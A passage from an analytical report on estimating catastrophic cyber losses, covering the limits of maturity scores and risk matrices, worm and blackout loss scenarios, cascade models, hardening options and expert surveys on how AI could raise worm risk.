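Even careful staff can grade the same practice differently. C2M2 defines "largely implemented" as complete but with a recognised opportunity for improvement, and "partially implemented" as incomplete with several such opportunities. Two teams could easily disagree about which applies, and a single answer can decide whether a domain reaches a level. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal categories very differently even after reading guidelines on their meaning.

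Maturity scores would become less reliable if a funder paid companies by the level they reached, because companies would then have a reason to inflate their scores. Energy companies have little reason to do so in the C2M2 sessions that the US government runs for them. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* says the government never collects the results. Because the results are kept private, the department also can't use these sessions to test whether high scorers later suffer fewer attacks.

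The British government moved from self-assessment towards outside checks of its cyber security. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reports that by August 2024, GovAssure's reviewers had assessed 58 critical government systems and found significant gaps. According to Computer Weekly, an official later told MPs that relying on self-assessment had probably been unrealistic. This evidence doesn't show how much departments had overrated themselves, but it is a good reason not to allocate money by unchecked scores.

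### Two utilities with the same gain

Even an accurate maturity score would leave out most of what determines risk. Two water utilities might each spend $2 million a year to rise from level 2 to level 3 across all domains. One supplies a town that can draw on its neighbours in an emergency, while the other runs a control centre on which several million people depend. If the upgrade lowers the chance of a successful attack by the same amount at both, it removes more catastrophic risk at the second utility because an attack there would harm more people.

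| | Town utility | Regional utility |
|---|---|---|
| Change in level | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Yearly cost of upgrade | $2 million | $2 million |
| Yearly chance of a serious attack | 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 50%, falling to 40% | 50%, falling to 40% |
| Loss if it succeeds | $100 million | $12 billion |
| Expected loss averted per year | $20,000 | $12 million |
| Catastrophic loss averted per dollar | $0 | $6 |

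A funder who looked only at maturity levels would have no reason to prefer either one. A funder who helped the lowest scorers first could do worse, because they would have helped the town utility first if it had started at level 1.

Companies using C2M2 are expected to describe the threats they face and rank their equipment by importance. A company earns the level for making the ranking, regardless of its content. "Importance" means importance to the company's own service, so the grade doesn't count losses to other people. The company also chooses which part of its operations to assess, so a level 3 might apply to one plant and not to the control centre.

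Maturity scores also leave out the risk from shared suppliers. Suppose half of the serious attacks on the regional utility would come through a vendor with remote access to 30 utilities, and the upgrade would stop none of those attacks. The upgrade then averts $6 million a year, or $3 per dollar spent, instead of $12 million. C2M2 has a domain for supplier risk, but it measures how well each company manages its own suppliers. All 30 utilities could reach level 3 in that domain and still depend on the same vendor, and none of their scores would include the chance that they all fail together.

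The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with one supplier's faulty update, was a failure of this kind. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025), a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, cites an insurer's estimate that the outage cost $5.4 billion. The insurer put airlines' losses at $860 million, although Delta alone reported at least $500 million. *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls* (Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues, 2016) had already called for research on how harm spreads between organisations that share technology.

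### Risk matrices can reverse the order

Once an assessment has found gaps, managers often decide which to close first by using a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks into categories such as low, medium and high by their probability and damage. Cox showed mathematically in 2008 that such grids can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a risk grid rates a yearly probability below 1% as low and one above 10% as high, and rates any loss between $100 million and $10 billion as medium. One risk is a 12% yearly chance of losing $150 million. Another is a 0.9% yearly chance of losing $9 billion. Both losses are rated medium, so the grid ranks the first risk higher for its higher probability. But the second risk has an expected loss of $81 million a year, compared with $18 million for the first.

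Moving the boundaries wouldn't fix this. Cox considered a modest requirement called weak consistency, under which every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom category. In a grid that meets it, a top cell and a bottom cell can never share an edge. Expected loss rises along any such edge because one of the two quantities increases, so a risk just inside the bottom cell near the high end is larger than a risk just inside the top cell near the low end. The grid therefore needs a middle category between the two, and comparisons with that category can still be wrong.

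The errors are worst when rare events do the most damage and common events do the least, as Eight to Late (2009) explains. A grid can then be less accurate than a coin toss. For example, a grid might score probability and damage from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. If every risk's two values add up to 0.75, the grid rates a risk low when both values are below 0.5 and medium when one is above 0.5. But the product of the two values is always above 0.125 for the low risks and below 0.125 for the medium ones, so the grid puts every pair of low and medium risks in the wrong order. Real cyber losses don't lie on a line like this, but they do combine frequent small events with rare huge ones.

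Better design helps a little. If each category covers a fivefold range, very large and very small risks will land far apart, though two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of almost 25. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a redesigned grid with the same shape as the one in Britain's 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public using the redesigned grid got 11 of 18 comparisons right. If each question offered two risks, guessing would have produced about nine correct answers.

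Even a perfect grid would only rank risks. The largest risk may be one that no affordable option can reduce, so a funder also needs to know how much each option would reduce risk and what it would cost.

### What scores can do

Some kinds of score do predict ordinary incidents. Bitsight sells security ratings based on externally visible signs such as outdated software and infected machines. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with the broker's own records of insurance claims and notifications from 2018 to 2021. The overall rating and 13 of its components were correlated with incidents. The component for how quickly an organisation fixes important flaws had the strongest correlation, which fits the field evidence on patching.

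Bitsight rated the firms without seeing the claims data, so neither it nor the insured firms could tailor the scores to the outcome. This makes the result better evidence than a self-assessment, although Bitsight uses it to promote its product and confounding remains possible. The headline finding is also only that the result is statistically significant, which does not mean the effect is large. With 10,000 organisations in each group, a difference between a 2.0% and a 2.5% yearly incident rate would be significant.

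The correlations provide almost no evidence about the largest losses. The study counted any malicious attack that led to a claim or notification, so a small theft and a ruinous shutdown each counted as one incident. An accident like the CrowdStrike outage wouldn't have counted. On Johansmeyer's list of major cyber losses, no event in those four years reached $10 billion. The data therefore can't show whether highly rated organisations would do better in a catastrophe, or whether one organisation's rating is related to how far a failure spreads.

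There is less evidence that being graded makes an organisation safer. In 2025, auditors rated the US health department's security programme "not effective" for the sixth year in a row, according to HHS OIG, the department's inspector general, so yearly grades had evidently not been enough to bring it up to standard. A high grade isn't proof of safety either. Williams Adley, an audit firm, rated another federal department effective in 2025, with nine of ten domains at level 4 or above, but still found 16 problems.

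Scores are more useful as a minimum standard and a checklist. C2M2's designers intended companies of any size to be able to reach level 1 in all ten domains. That is a reasonable goal, because a utility can't patch a controller it doesn't know it owns. The checklist also includes measures that matter in a disaster, such as separating office and plant networks. Israeli firms that said they had fully followed official security guidance had somewhat fewer incidents than other firms, which is weak but encouraging evidence for checklists.

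Assessments can also find gaps that nobody had been looking for. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports low maturity in asset management, monitoring and response planning across British departments. It also counts at least 228 outdated systems whose vulnerability the government didn't know. A funder could use results like these to decide where to investigate first, but would have to estimate what an attack on each system could do before deciding what to buy.

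### Measuring harm instead

*Counting the Costs in Cybersecurity* (Scott, 2024) distinguishes attributes from outcomes, which explains why a maturity score can rise without a matching fall in risk. Attributes describe the state of computer systems and their defences, such as the number of known flaws or the share of firms that use multi-factor authentication. By the same logic, a maturity level is an attribute. Outcomes are the harm that results, which Scott divides into financial loss, physical harm, disruption and compromised information. According to Scott, the link between an attribute and an outcome is only a hypothesis until someone tests it with data.

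Some security rules that seem reasonable turn out not to reduce risk. NIST used to recommend complicated passwords that people changed often. Users responded by rotating between similar passwords and adding predictable endings such as "123!", which attackers learned to guess. An organisation that enforced the rule would have scored well on a checklist while its accounts became easier to break into.

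Data on outcomes are poor. Estimates of the world's cyber losses in 2022 range from about $5 billion in reported incidents to more than $8 trillion. American listed companies must report serious cyber incidents to the financial regulator, the SEC, but Scott found that only seven of nearly 200 reports gave a cost. Scott proposes requiring companies that report to the SEC, or to CISA under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, to update each report at least once with an estimate of the harm and the method behind it. A single federal office would then combine and publish the results, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for prices.

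This would help most with routine harm, where there are enough incidents to compare. It could also settle some basic facts about catastrophes. Johansmeyer's list leaves out the SolarWinds breach, a spying campaign discovered in December 2020 that reached its victims through a software update. Scott cites a figure of $100 billion for the response alone, which was a forecast published a month after the discovery. If the forecast was right, the list omits the most expensive cyber event on record, but if the true cost was below $10 billion, SolarWinds wasn't a catastrophe by the threshold in the examples here.

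No reporting rule can supply loss data for disasters that haven't happened, and Scott warns that several years of falling losses could precede a very large one. Scott therefore still sees a use for attributes in judging catastrophic risk, much as analysts use debt ratios to judge the risk of a financial crisis. Scott's candidates include how many organisations depend on the same provider, how resilient cloud systems are and how long firms take to patch. For a water system, the equivalents might be how many people rely on one control centre and how many days staff can run the pumps by hand. Both have units, so unlike a maturity level they can go directly into an estimate of the losses from a particular attack.

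## Disaster scenarios and models of cascading failure

Knowing how many people rely on one control centre, or how long its staff can run the pumps by hand, helps only once someone has described a particular attack and worked out what it would cost. Scenario models do this. They assume that the attack happens and then, in the simplest version, multiply a few quantities:

loss = systems hit × daily loss per system × days out of action × (1 + knock-on loss per dollar of direct loss)

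Disaster scenarios and models of cascading failure estimate the direct loss to victims and the knock-on loss to their suppliers and customers. The result is the consequence term, C, in the formula for catastrophic loss averted per dollar. For disasters that have never happened, there is hardly any other way to estimate C.

### The Bashe scenarios

*Bashe attack* (2019) is probably the best-known cyber disaster study. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies built its scenarios for CyRiM, a research project in Singapore whose backers include the insurance market Lloyd's of London. Malware spreads between companies around the world by email, encrypts their files and demands a ransom. In the mildest version, S1, it works on 43% of the world's devices and encrypts nearly 30 million of them within a day. In S2 and X1 it works on 97% of devices, and in X1 it also deletes backups.

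| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Knock-on loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total loss | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |
| Total loss per infected company | $340,000 | $317,000 | $315,000 |

The calculation starts with the share of companies infected, which in S1 is between 1% and 9% depending on their size and sector. CyRiM based these shares on past malware and expert opinion. It then estimates how far the malware spreads inside each company, which determines how much revenue the company loses over the next 30 days. A company with more than 40% of its devices infected loses half its revenue for five days, 45% for the next five and less after that, for a total of about seven days' revenue. A company with under 10% infected loses half a day's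 revenue. Cleaning each infected device costs another $350. Finally, a multiplier for each sector adds the knock-on losses.

Halstead and Righetti couldn't tell what the revenue losses are based on. They also found no details of how CyRiM calculated the multipliers, beyond a statement that it used a database of trade between the world's industries. Lost revenue and knock-on losses make up $76 billion of the $85 billion in S1, so nearly the whole estimate depends on these two steps, which an outsider can't check.

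The multipliers may be too low. In all three scenarios, a dollar of direct loss leads to about 45 cents of knock-on loss. The academic study of NotPetya found about $4 of knock-on loss per direct dollar, which would raise the S1 total to about $300 billion. But the NotPetya ratio comes from only eight directly hit firms and may include sales that simply moved to rivals, so it is probably too high for a typical company.

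The model also seems to give backups almost no value. The malware deletes them in X1 but not in S2, yet the loss per infected company is about the same. The larger number of infected companies can explain nearly all of the extra $34 billion in X1. The model is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to pay for better backups.

Other choices probably make the totals too low. CyRiM left out public institutions and companies with fewer than 20 employees. It also assumed that the malware usually reaches only 10% to 20% of a company's devices. But according to a report that Halstead and Righetti cite, WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the telecoms company Telefónica.

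### Worse versions of WannaCry and NotPetya

The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya did less damage than they could have, because WannaCry had an accidental off switch and NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti made three rough estimates of what worse versions would have cost that year.

| Starting point | Calculation | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry's rate of spread | Infections keep doubling for 2 to 13 more hours, each costing the same | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
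| NotPetya's cost to Ukraine | A claimed 0.5% of GDP, applied to the whole world economy | $408 billion |
| Computers NotPetya ruined in Ukraine | 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion as published, though these inputs give $50 billion |

The WannaCry estimate covers such a wide range because infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. Four more hours of spread would have cost $21 billion and eight more hours $210 billion. After 13 hours the worm would have infected all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers, assuming nobody had installed the patch.

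Halstead and Righetti think the larger figures are too high because a real worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect, which gives defenders time to disconnect systems and install patches. But the slowdown helps only if defenders can act within hours. In a standard epidemic model with the same starting rate, the worm would infect about 200 million computers in those 13 hours and reach 90% of the vulnerable ones less than four hours later.

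Losses also don't rise in proportion to infections. A company with 10% of its computers infected may already have to shut down, so infecting the other 90% adds less to the loss. Cleaning 100 million machines may cost less than 100 times as much as cleaning a million, because technicians can reuse the same methods. Halstead and Righetti's subjective guess is that this makes losses above $100 billion less plausible.

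The two estimates based on Ukraine also have weaknesses. The $25 billion figure is half the amount its own inputs produce, and it covers the cost of replacing computers but not lost business. The $408 billion figure depends on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that nobody can verify. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" in the same article that reported the claim.

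Halstead and Righetti then used the Bashe scenarios as a check. These imply a loss of less than $3,000 per infected computer, compared with about $17,000 for NotPetya. They also imply tens of millions of infections instead of hundreds of millions. The comparison isn't exact, since a worm that doesn't need anyone to open an email might spread further.

Security has also improved since 2017. Modern firewalls and monitoring tools can recognise a worm by its behaviour, so the worst damage possible then is probably near the upper end of what is possible now. Halstead and Righetti put the upper bound on damage from a worm today at roughly $150 billion and the lower bound at $10 billion.

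This range seems reasonable, but its upper bound comes from the Bashe scenarios and so depends on the same opaque steps. The range is also wide enough that the value chosen from it would decide most comparisons. An option that prevents a fixed share of such attacks is worth 15 times as much if each attack costs $150 billion as if each costs $10 billion.

### A blackout affecting 100 million people

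In its study of the US power grid, GovAI started with a loss of $100 billion and worked backward to the size of blackout that would cause it. It estimated that 100 million people would have to lose power for about a week, which is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

A rough calculation supports this. The first known blackout caused by a cyberattack, in Ukraine in December 2015, left hundreds of thousands of homes without electricity for six hours, according to Allianz Commercial (2026). Assuming 250,000 homes with an average of 2.5 people each, that is about 4 million person-hours without power. A week without power for 100 million people is about 17 billion person-hours, roughly 4,500 times as many.

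GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make such an attack easy. The main difficulty is operational, since attackers would have to coordinate many different skills across dozens to hundreds of targets. This is somewhat reassuring about the threat from small groups. It also suggests that defenders benefit from making each target a separate problem, for instance by not running the same software at every site.

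GovAI leans towards a $10 billion threshold for costly safeguards, partly because attacks of that size look easier than $100 billion ones. Another reason is that an AI system that let low-skilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would probably create more serious dangers in other areas too, so a safeguard aimed only at the blackout would miss the larger problem. The most capable states may already be able to cause such a blackout, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them more than lack of skill, so it is unclear how much advances in AI would add to the risk from them. If losses rise in proportion to person-hours without power, a $10 billion attack could leave 10 million people without power for a week, which is still hundreds of times the size of the Ukrainian outage.

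Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre published a much higher estimate in 2015. Their scenario cuts off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Top $1 Trillion in Damage*. GovAI's blackout affects slightly more people but costs less than half as much. The difference must come from how long the power stays off and how much each day without it costs. Utilities can influence both by keeping spare equipment and helping hospitals and waterworks run without the grid.

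### How losses spread from one sector to another

Most estimates of knock-on loss use an input-output model, which divides the economy into sectors and records how much each depends on the others. A small example has two sectors, transport with an output of $1 billion a day and factories with an output of $2 billion a day. Each 1% of transport that stops cuts factory output by 0.4% because parts don't arrive, and each 1% of factory output that stops cuts transport by 0.5% because there is less to carry.

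Suppose an attack directly stops 20% of transport. If T and F are the shares of output that transport and factories lose, then

T = 20% + 0.5F

F = 0.4T

The solution is T = 25% and F = 10%. The initial 20% loss in transport causes an 8% loss in factories, which causes another 4% loss in transport, then another 1.6% in factories, and so on in ever smaller rounds. The economy loses $450 million a day, with $250 million in transport and $200 million in factories. The attack directly caused only $200 million of that.

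A dynamic version of the model adds recovery. *Estimates of the macroeconomic costs of cyber‐attacks* uses this version, mainly with American data, and says its main advantage is that it can capture network effects. In the simplest form, each sector closes a fixed share k of its remaining gap every day. The gap is the output the sector has lost beyond the loss caused by the other sector's disruption. The total loss in the example is then $450 million divided by k, which is $4.5 billion if sectors close 10% of the gap each day and $2.25 billion if they close 20%. Doubling the speed of recovery therefore halves both the direct and the knock-on losses.

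The basic model leaves out substitution, or switching to another supplier or route. If half of the stranded parts could travel some other way, factories would lose only 0.2% of output for each 1% of transport lost, and the daily knock-on loss would fall from $250 million to $111 million. Factories may also have enough parts in stock to last a short outage, or make up lost production later with overtime. A model that ignores these factors will usually overstate the loss.

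It can also understate the loss, because it assumes that output falls in proportion to the missing inputs. A car plant that is missing one essential part stops production entirely rather than losing 1% of its output.

### Six scenarios on the same scale

Scenarios from different organisations are hard to compare because the organisations use different methods and count different losses. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes an attempt to solve this by running six widely discussed scenarios through one dynamic input-output model of the American economy.

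| Scenario | Estimated US loss | Above $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals lose their records and systems | $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion | Depends on assumptions |
| Several critical sectors fail at once | $24.2 billion to $47.1 billion | Yes |
| Extortion of industrial control systems | $11.6 billion to $34.8 billion | Yes |
| City government services fail | $23.3 billion | Yes |
| Internet backbone fails for about a week | $1.5 billion | No |
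| A major cloud provider fails | $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion | No |

The hospital estimate varies tenfold, depending on how badly the attack disrupts hospitals and how quickly they recover. Those two factors alone determine whether the scenario reaches the $10 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The ranges also change between publications. The original paper, *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Eling, Elvedi and Falco, 2023), gave a range of $0.7 billion to $35 billion for its six scenarios. The highest figure in the later article is nearly twice the top of that range.

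Eling concludes that insurers could cover losses of this size, since the largest is about half of what Hurricane Katrina cost. This may be right about the financial losses, but it doesn't account for patients who die because a hospital can't treat them.

The low estimate for a cloud failure is hard to accept. It assumes quick recovery, but the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which also began with a single supplier, cost an estimated $5.4 billion, more than four times the model's highest figure for a cloud provider. Future recoveries may be slower too. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to replace some of the people who run critical infrastructure, which would leave fewer chances for anyone to step in when it fails. AI also depends on the same power, water and telecoms networks that it increasingly helps to run, so a failure in one could worsen a failure in the other.

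Pal, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory to Quantitatively Estimate and Bound Systemic Cyber Risk*, took a more mathematical approach. Instead of estimating one disaster, they looked for limits on how likely very large total losses are once an attack has spread through a supply network. The total loss is

A = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

where N is the number of firms affected and each R is one firm's loss. N is itself uncertain and depends on how many firms are connected to the one that failed.

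The network can make total losses heavy-tailed even when no single firm loses much. If each victim loses about $5 million, a $10 billion loss requires about 2,000 victims, so the chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that N, the number of victims, exceeds 2,000. Suppose one attack in ten affects more than 200 firms. If N has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, one attack in 100 affects more than 2,000 firms. With an exponent of 2, one in 1,000 does. Supplier concentration can therefore matter more than how well the average customer protects itself.

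Pal and colleagues cover three combinations of assumptions, but not the one that seems to fit a catastrophe best. They say that firms' losses are probably related, and that the number of victims is likely to be heavy-tailed when a power grid or large cloud provider fails. They model related losses only with a light-tailed number of victims, and a heavy-tailed number of victims only with independent losses. Their results are a useful start for insurers, but they don't yet give an upper bound for the worst events.

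### Which part of the loss each option reduces

Protecting a shared supplier mainly reduces the number of systems hit, and faster recovery reduces the number of days they are out of action. Other options limit the worst an attacker can make a machine do. Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* describes one such method, consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, from the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out exactly how the plant delivers them, and redesign the plant so that no digital command can cause the most catastrophic failures. For example, a mechanical valve can release excess pressure whatever the control computer does.

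The three approaches can have very different effects on the same attack. Suppose 200 industrial companies depend on one software supplier, and an attack through that supplier shuts them all down. Each company loses $5 million a day for ten days, and each dollar of direct loss causes 50 cents of knock-on loss, so the attack costs $15 billion. One attack in ten also breaks equipment, which extends the outage to 100 days and raises the loss to $150 billion.

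| | Usual attack (nine in ten) | Attack that breaks equipment (one in ten) | Average loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | $15 billion | $150 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Supplier splits its customers between two separate systems | $7.5 billion | $75 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Engineers make equipment damage impossible | $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Companies restore their computers in five days | $7.5 billion | $150 billion | $21.8 billion |

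Splitting the supplier's system helps in both cases, as long as the attacker can't break into both halves. Preventing equipment damage makes no difference in nine out of ten attacks, but on average it saves almost as much as splitting the system. Restoring computers faster helps in the usual attack but doesn't repair damaged equipment such as turbines.

The comparison also depends on the loss threshold for a catastrophe. At $10 billion, preventing equipment damage and restoring computers faster each avert $13.5 billion of catastrophic loss per attack. Faster recovery does as well only because it cuts the loss from the usual attack from $15 billion to $7.5 billion, which no longer counts as catastrophic. Half of the loss it appears to avert still occurs. At a $100 billion threshold, faster recovery averts no catastrophic loss, while each of the other two options averts $15 billion per attack.

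Losses also depend on how quickly a company recovers. Under CyRiM's assumptions, a badly infected company incurs about 70% of its total revenue loss in the first ten days. Full recovery on day ten therefore avoids only about 30% of the loss, while full recovery on day five avoids about 64%. A recovery plan that takes two weeks to work may do little to reduce losses from this kind of attack, though it could reduce them a lot in a long blackout.

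Consequence-driven engineering is especially useful when nobody knows how good attackers will become. A mechanical valve works equally well against any remote attacker, while faster patching may lose much of its value if attackers find new flaws more quickly. Steffenson also argues that a one-time redesign becomes a better investment as constant monitoring and response become more expensive. That is plausible, but Steffenson gives no figures and the laboratory is promoting its own method. Redesigning an old plant could be very expensive, and the remaining loss can still be large, as with the $15 billion in the example.

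If customers bear most of the loss, their supplier has too little reason to pay for hardening. This is the same problem of external costs that the economic models describe.

### A size without a probability

All these figures are losses per attack. If the attack on the software supplier has a 1% chance of happening each year, splitting the system averts about $142 million in expected losses a year. If the chance is 0.1%, it averts about $14 million. At a cost of $50 million a year, splitting the system is worth the money only in the first case.

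Scenarios can still help rank options that limit the damage from the same attack, because the probability of the attack multiplies every saving equally. They can't show whether the best of those options is worth buying, or whether it beats an option aimed at a different disaster.

A scenario can't supply the missing probability, because its designers choose details that are severe and plausible, not representative. CyRiM describes Bashe as a stress test, not a prediction. Its researchers proposed eleven scenarios and narrowed them to six, from which industry experts and advisers picked two for full reports. The exact sequence of events in any of them will almost certainly never happen. A funder needs the probability of a loss at least as large as the scenario's, whatever events cause it.

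CyRiM says that X1 corresponds to the 95th percentile of confidence. This seems to describe how pessimistic its assumptions are, but doesn't mean that such an attack has a 5% chance of happening in any year. Halstead and Righetti doubt the premise that a criminal gang would launch the attack, because gangs probably couldn't develop the necessary tools and can make more money from targeted attacks.

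Fortune (2015) reported that the 2015 blackout scenario had a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200 years and described this as an estimate of likelihood. Taken literally, that means a 0.5% chance each year of losing $243 billion to $1 trillion, or an expected loss of $1.2 billion to $5 billion a year. But European insurance rules also require companies to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss, so the figure may reflect how severe a scenario Lloyd's wanted more than how often such a blackout would happen.

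Almost any hardening measure can look like a bargain when its cost is compared with the size of a disaster without considering the disaster's probability. Batteries International reports estimates from Centrii, a security company, that a coordinated attack on the batteries supporting the Texas grid would cost $12 billion to $65 billion, while bringing them up to a recognised security standard would cost $800 million to $2.8 billion. Even an upgrade that prevented the attack completely would pay for itself only if the chance of an attack during the upgrade's lifetime was at least 1.2% on the most favourable figures, or 23% on the least favourable.

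## What experts estimate, and how far to trust them

The missing probabilities have to come largely from expert judgement. Anyone who pays for protection against a rare attack already relies on somebody's opinion of how likely it is, even if nobody writes the number down. Expert elicitation turns such opinions into figures that others can check and combine.

### Asking for a number

Questions in an expert elicitation need to mean the same thing to everyone who answers them. Each should specify the kind of attack, the smallest loss that counts, the period and what to assume about AI. If the question is only "How likely is a serious worm?", one expert may have a $100 million loss in mind and another $100 billion. For their survey on computer worms, Halstead and Righetti twice tested draft questions on a few experts and forecasters, then rewrote them based on how people had understood them.

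Experts usually give a range as well as a best guess. A 90% range should contain the true value nine times out of ten, but most people make their ranges too narrow.

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is the best-known way to have experts revise their estimates after feedback. Experts first answer separately. A coordinator then sends everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to determine the group's answer.

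In an early experiment that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The highest first answer was 100 times the lowest, but by the end the highest was only about twice the lowest. Nobody ever learned the right answer, though, and people may also converge because they get tired of defending an unusual view.

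Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts deliberated in four stages about catastrophic risks. At the end, the two groups still disagreed widely about the risk from AI.

The method for combining experts' answers matters a lot for rare events. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The median is 1%, which gives an expected loss of $100 million a year, while the mean is 5.2%, which gives about $520 million. The median keeps one extreme answer from distorting the result, but it also ignores how high the highest estimate is, which is a drawback if that expert knows something the others don't.

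### Weighting experts by past performance

Medians and simple averages treat every expert alike. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. Across the questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

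With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four intervals. Cooke measures the departure from this pattern as

2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers in each interval and p is the share that should be there. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with five answers in each interval has missed half the time with ranges that should miss a tenth of the time, and scores about 0.00014.

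An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

The best evidence for performance weighting comes from Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), which covers 33 studies. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 studies on a score that combines calibration with narrow ranges. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration on the remaining questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights.

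Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the method's advantage might disappear on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. He held back one seed question at a time and found no clear benefit. Cooke replied that this test is unfair, because removing a question takes credit away from the experts who answered it well. Forecasting studies give some support to each side. Halstead and Righetti cite several in which a group's combined estimate was more accurate than its members' individual estimates, but also a 2026 study that traced most of the accuracy of prediction markets to a few skilled traders.

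Performance weighting seems worth trying where good seed questions exist. For computer worms, an organiser could ask how long it took to patch 80% of vulnerable Microsoft Exchange email servers during the 2021 attacks (10 days). An expert who gets this right knows something useful about patching, but may not know whether a government would release a worm during a war. Seed questions also can't include a sample of $100 billion cyberattacks.

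### A survey on AI and computer worms

In their survey, run between July 2025 and January 2026, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much the risk from data-damaging worms would rise if AI removed what Halstead and Righetti consider the main obstacle to building one. That obstacle is writing an "elite exploit", attack code that spreads without anyone clicking anything, takes nearly full control of a machine and works on software that more than 10 million systems use.

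Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered, though two of the experts completed only a short version. In the second wave, in December and January, 13 superforecasters and four experts answered. Participants received about $700 on average and a 16-page summary of the research, without the researchers' own estimates. They couldn't discuss their answers or revise them after seeing other people's, so this was not a Delphi study, though Halstead and Righetti suggest running one next time.

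Respondents compared a baseline, in which AI improved no further, with a scenario called "Elite Exploit Uplift", in which a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits within three months. Unless a question specified otherwise, the AI models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and modify them, and had no safeguards against misuse.

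Halstead and Righetti then estimated the risk in two ways. One was to ask for it directly. The other was to divide attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most powerful states, and calculate for each group

p = capability × willingness

Capability is the chance that an attacker in the group could build a worm within a year, and willingness is the chance that at least one member would release it if able. The chance of at least one attack is

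P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the chance that one group doesn't attack, so their product is the chance that none does. With two groups at 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one attack, P, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Adding the two chances would give 30%, because it double-counts the years in which both groups attack. Multiplying P by the damage from one worm gives the expected damage from the first major attack of the year. The researchers supplied the damage figures themselves. They left out later attacks because the first might lead either to better security or to copycats.

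### Who the attackers would be

The table multiplies the median answers from the second wave, assuming no further progress in AI. For example, the median superforecaster gave a team of ten experienced hackers a 25% chance of being able to write an elite exploit and a 50% chance of managing the rest of the work. Multiplying these by a 90% chance that at least one such team would be willing gives 11%.

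| Attackers | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | Under 0.1% | 0% | Under 0.1% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| The most capable states | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one group | 4% | 38% | 26% |

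Multiplying medians is cruder than the survey's own simulations, which drew thousands of values from the ranges people gave, but it shows where the groups disagree. Experts put the chance that the most capable states would be willing to release a worm at 35%, while superforecasters put it at 5%. Compared with the historical rate of about 13% a year for worms costing at least $1 billion, both groups' totals look high and the researchers' total looks low.

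This disagreement affects which hardening options to choose. If the experts are right, most of the risk comes from states that can find unknown flaws and keep trying for years, so containment may be worth more than faster patching. Measures that stop less capable attackers are worth more if criminal gangs account for a large part of the risk, as the superforecasters estimate.

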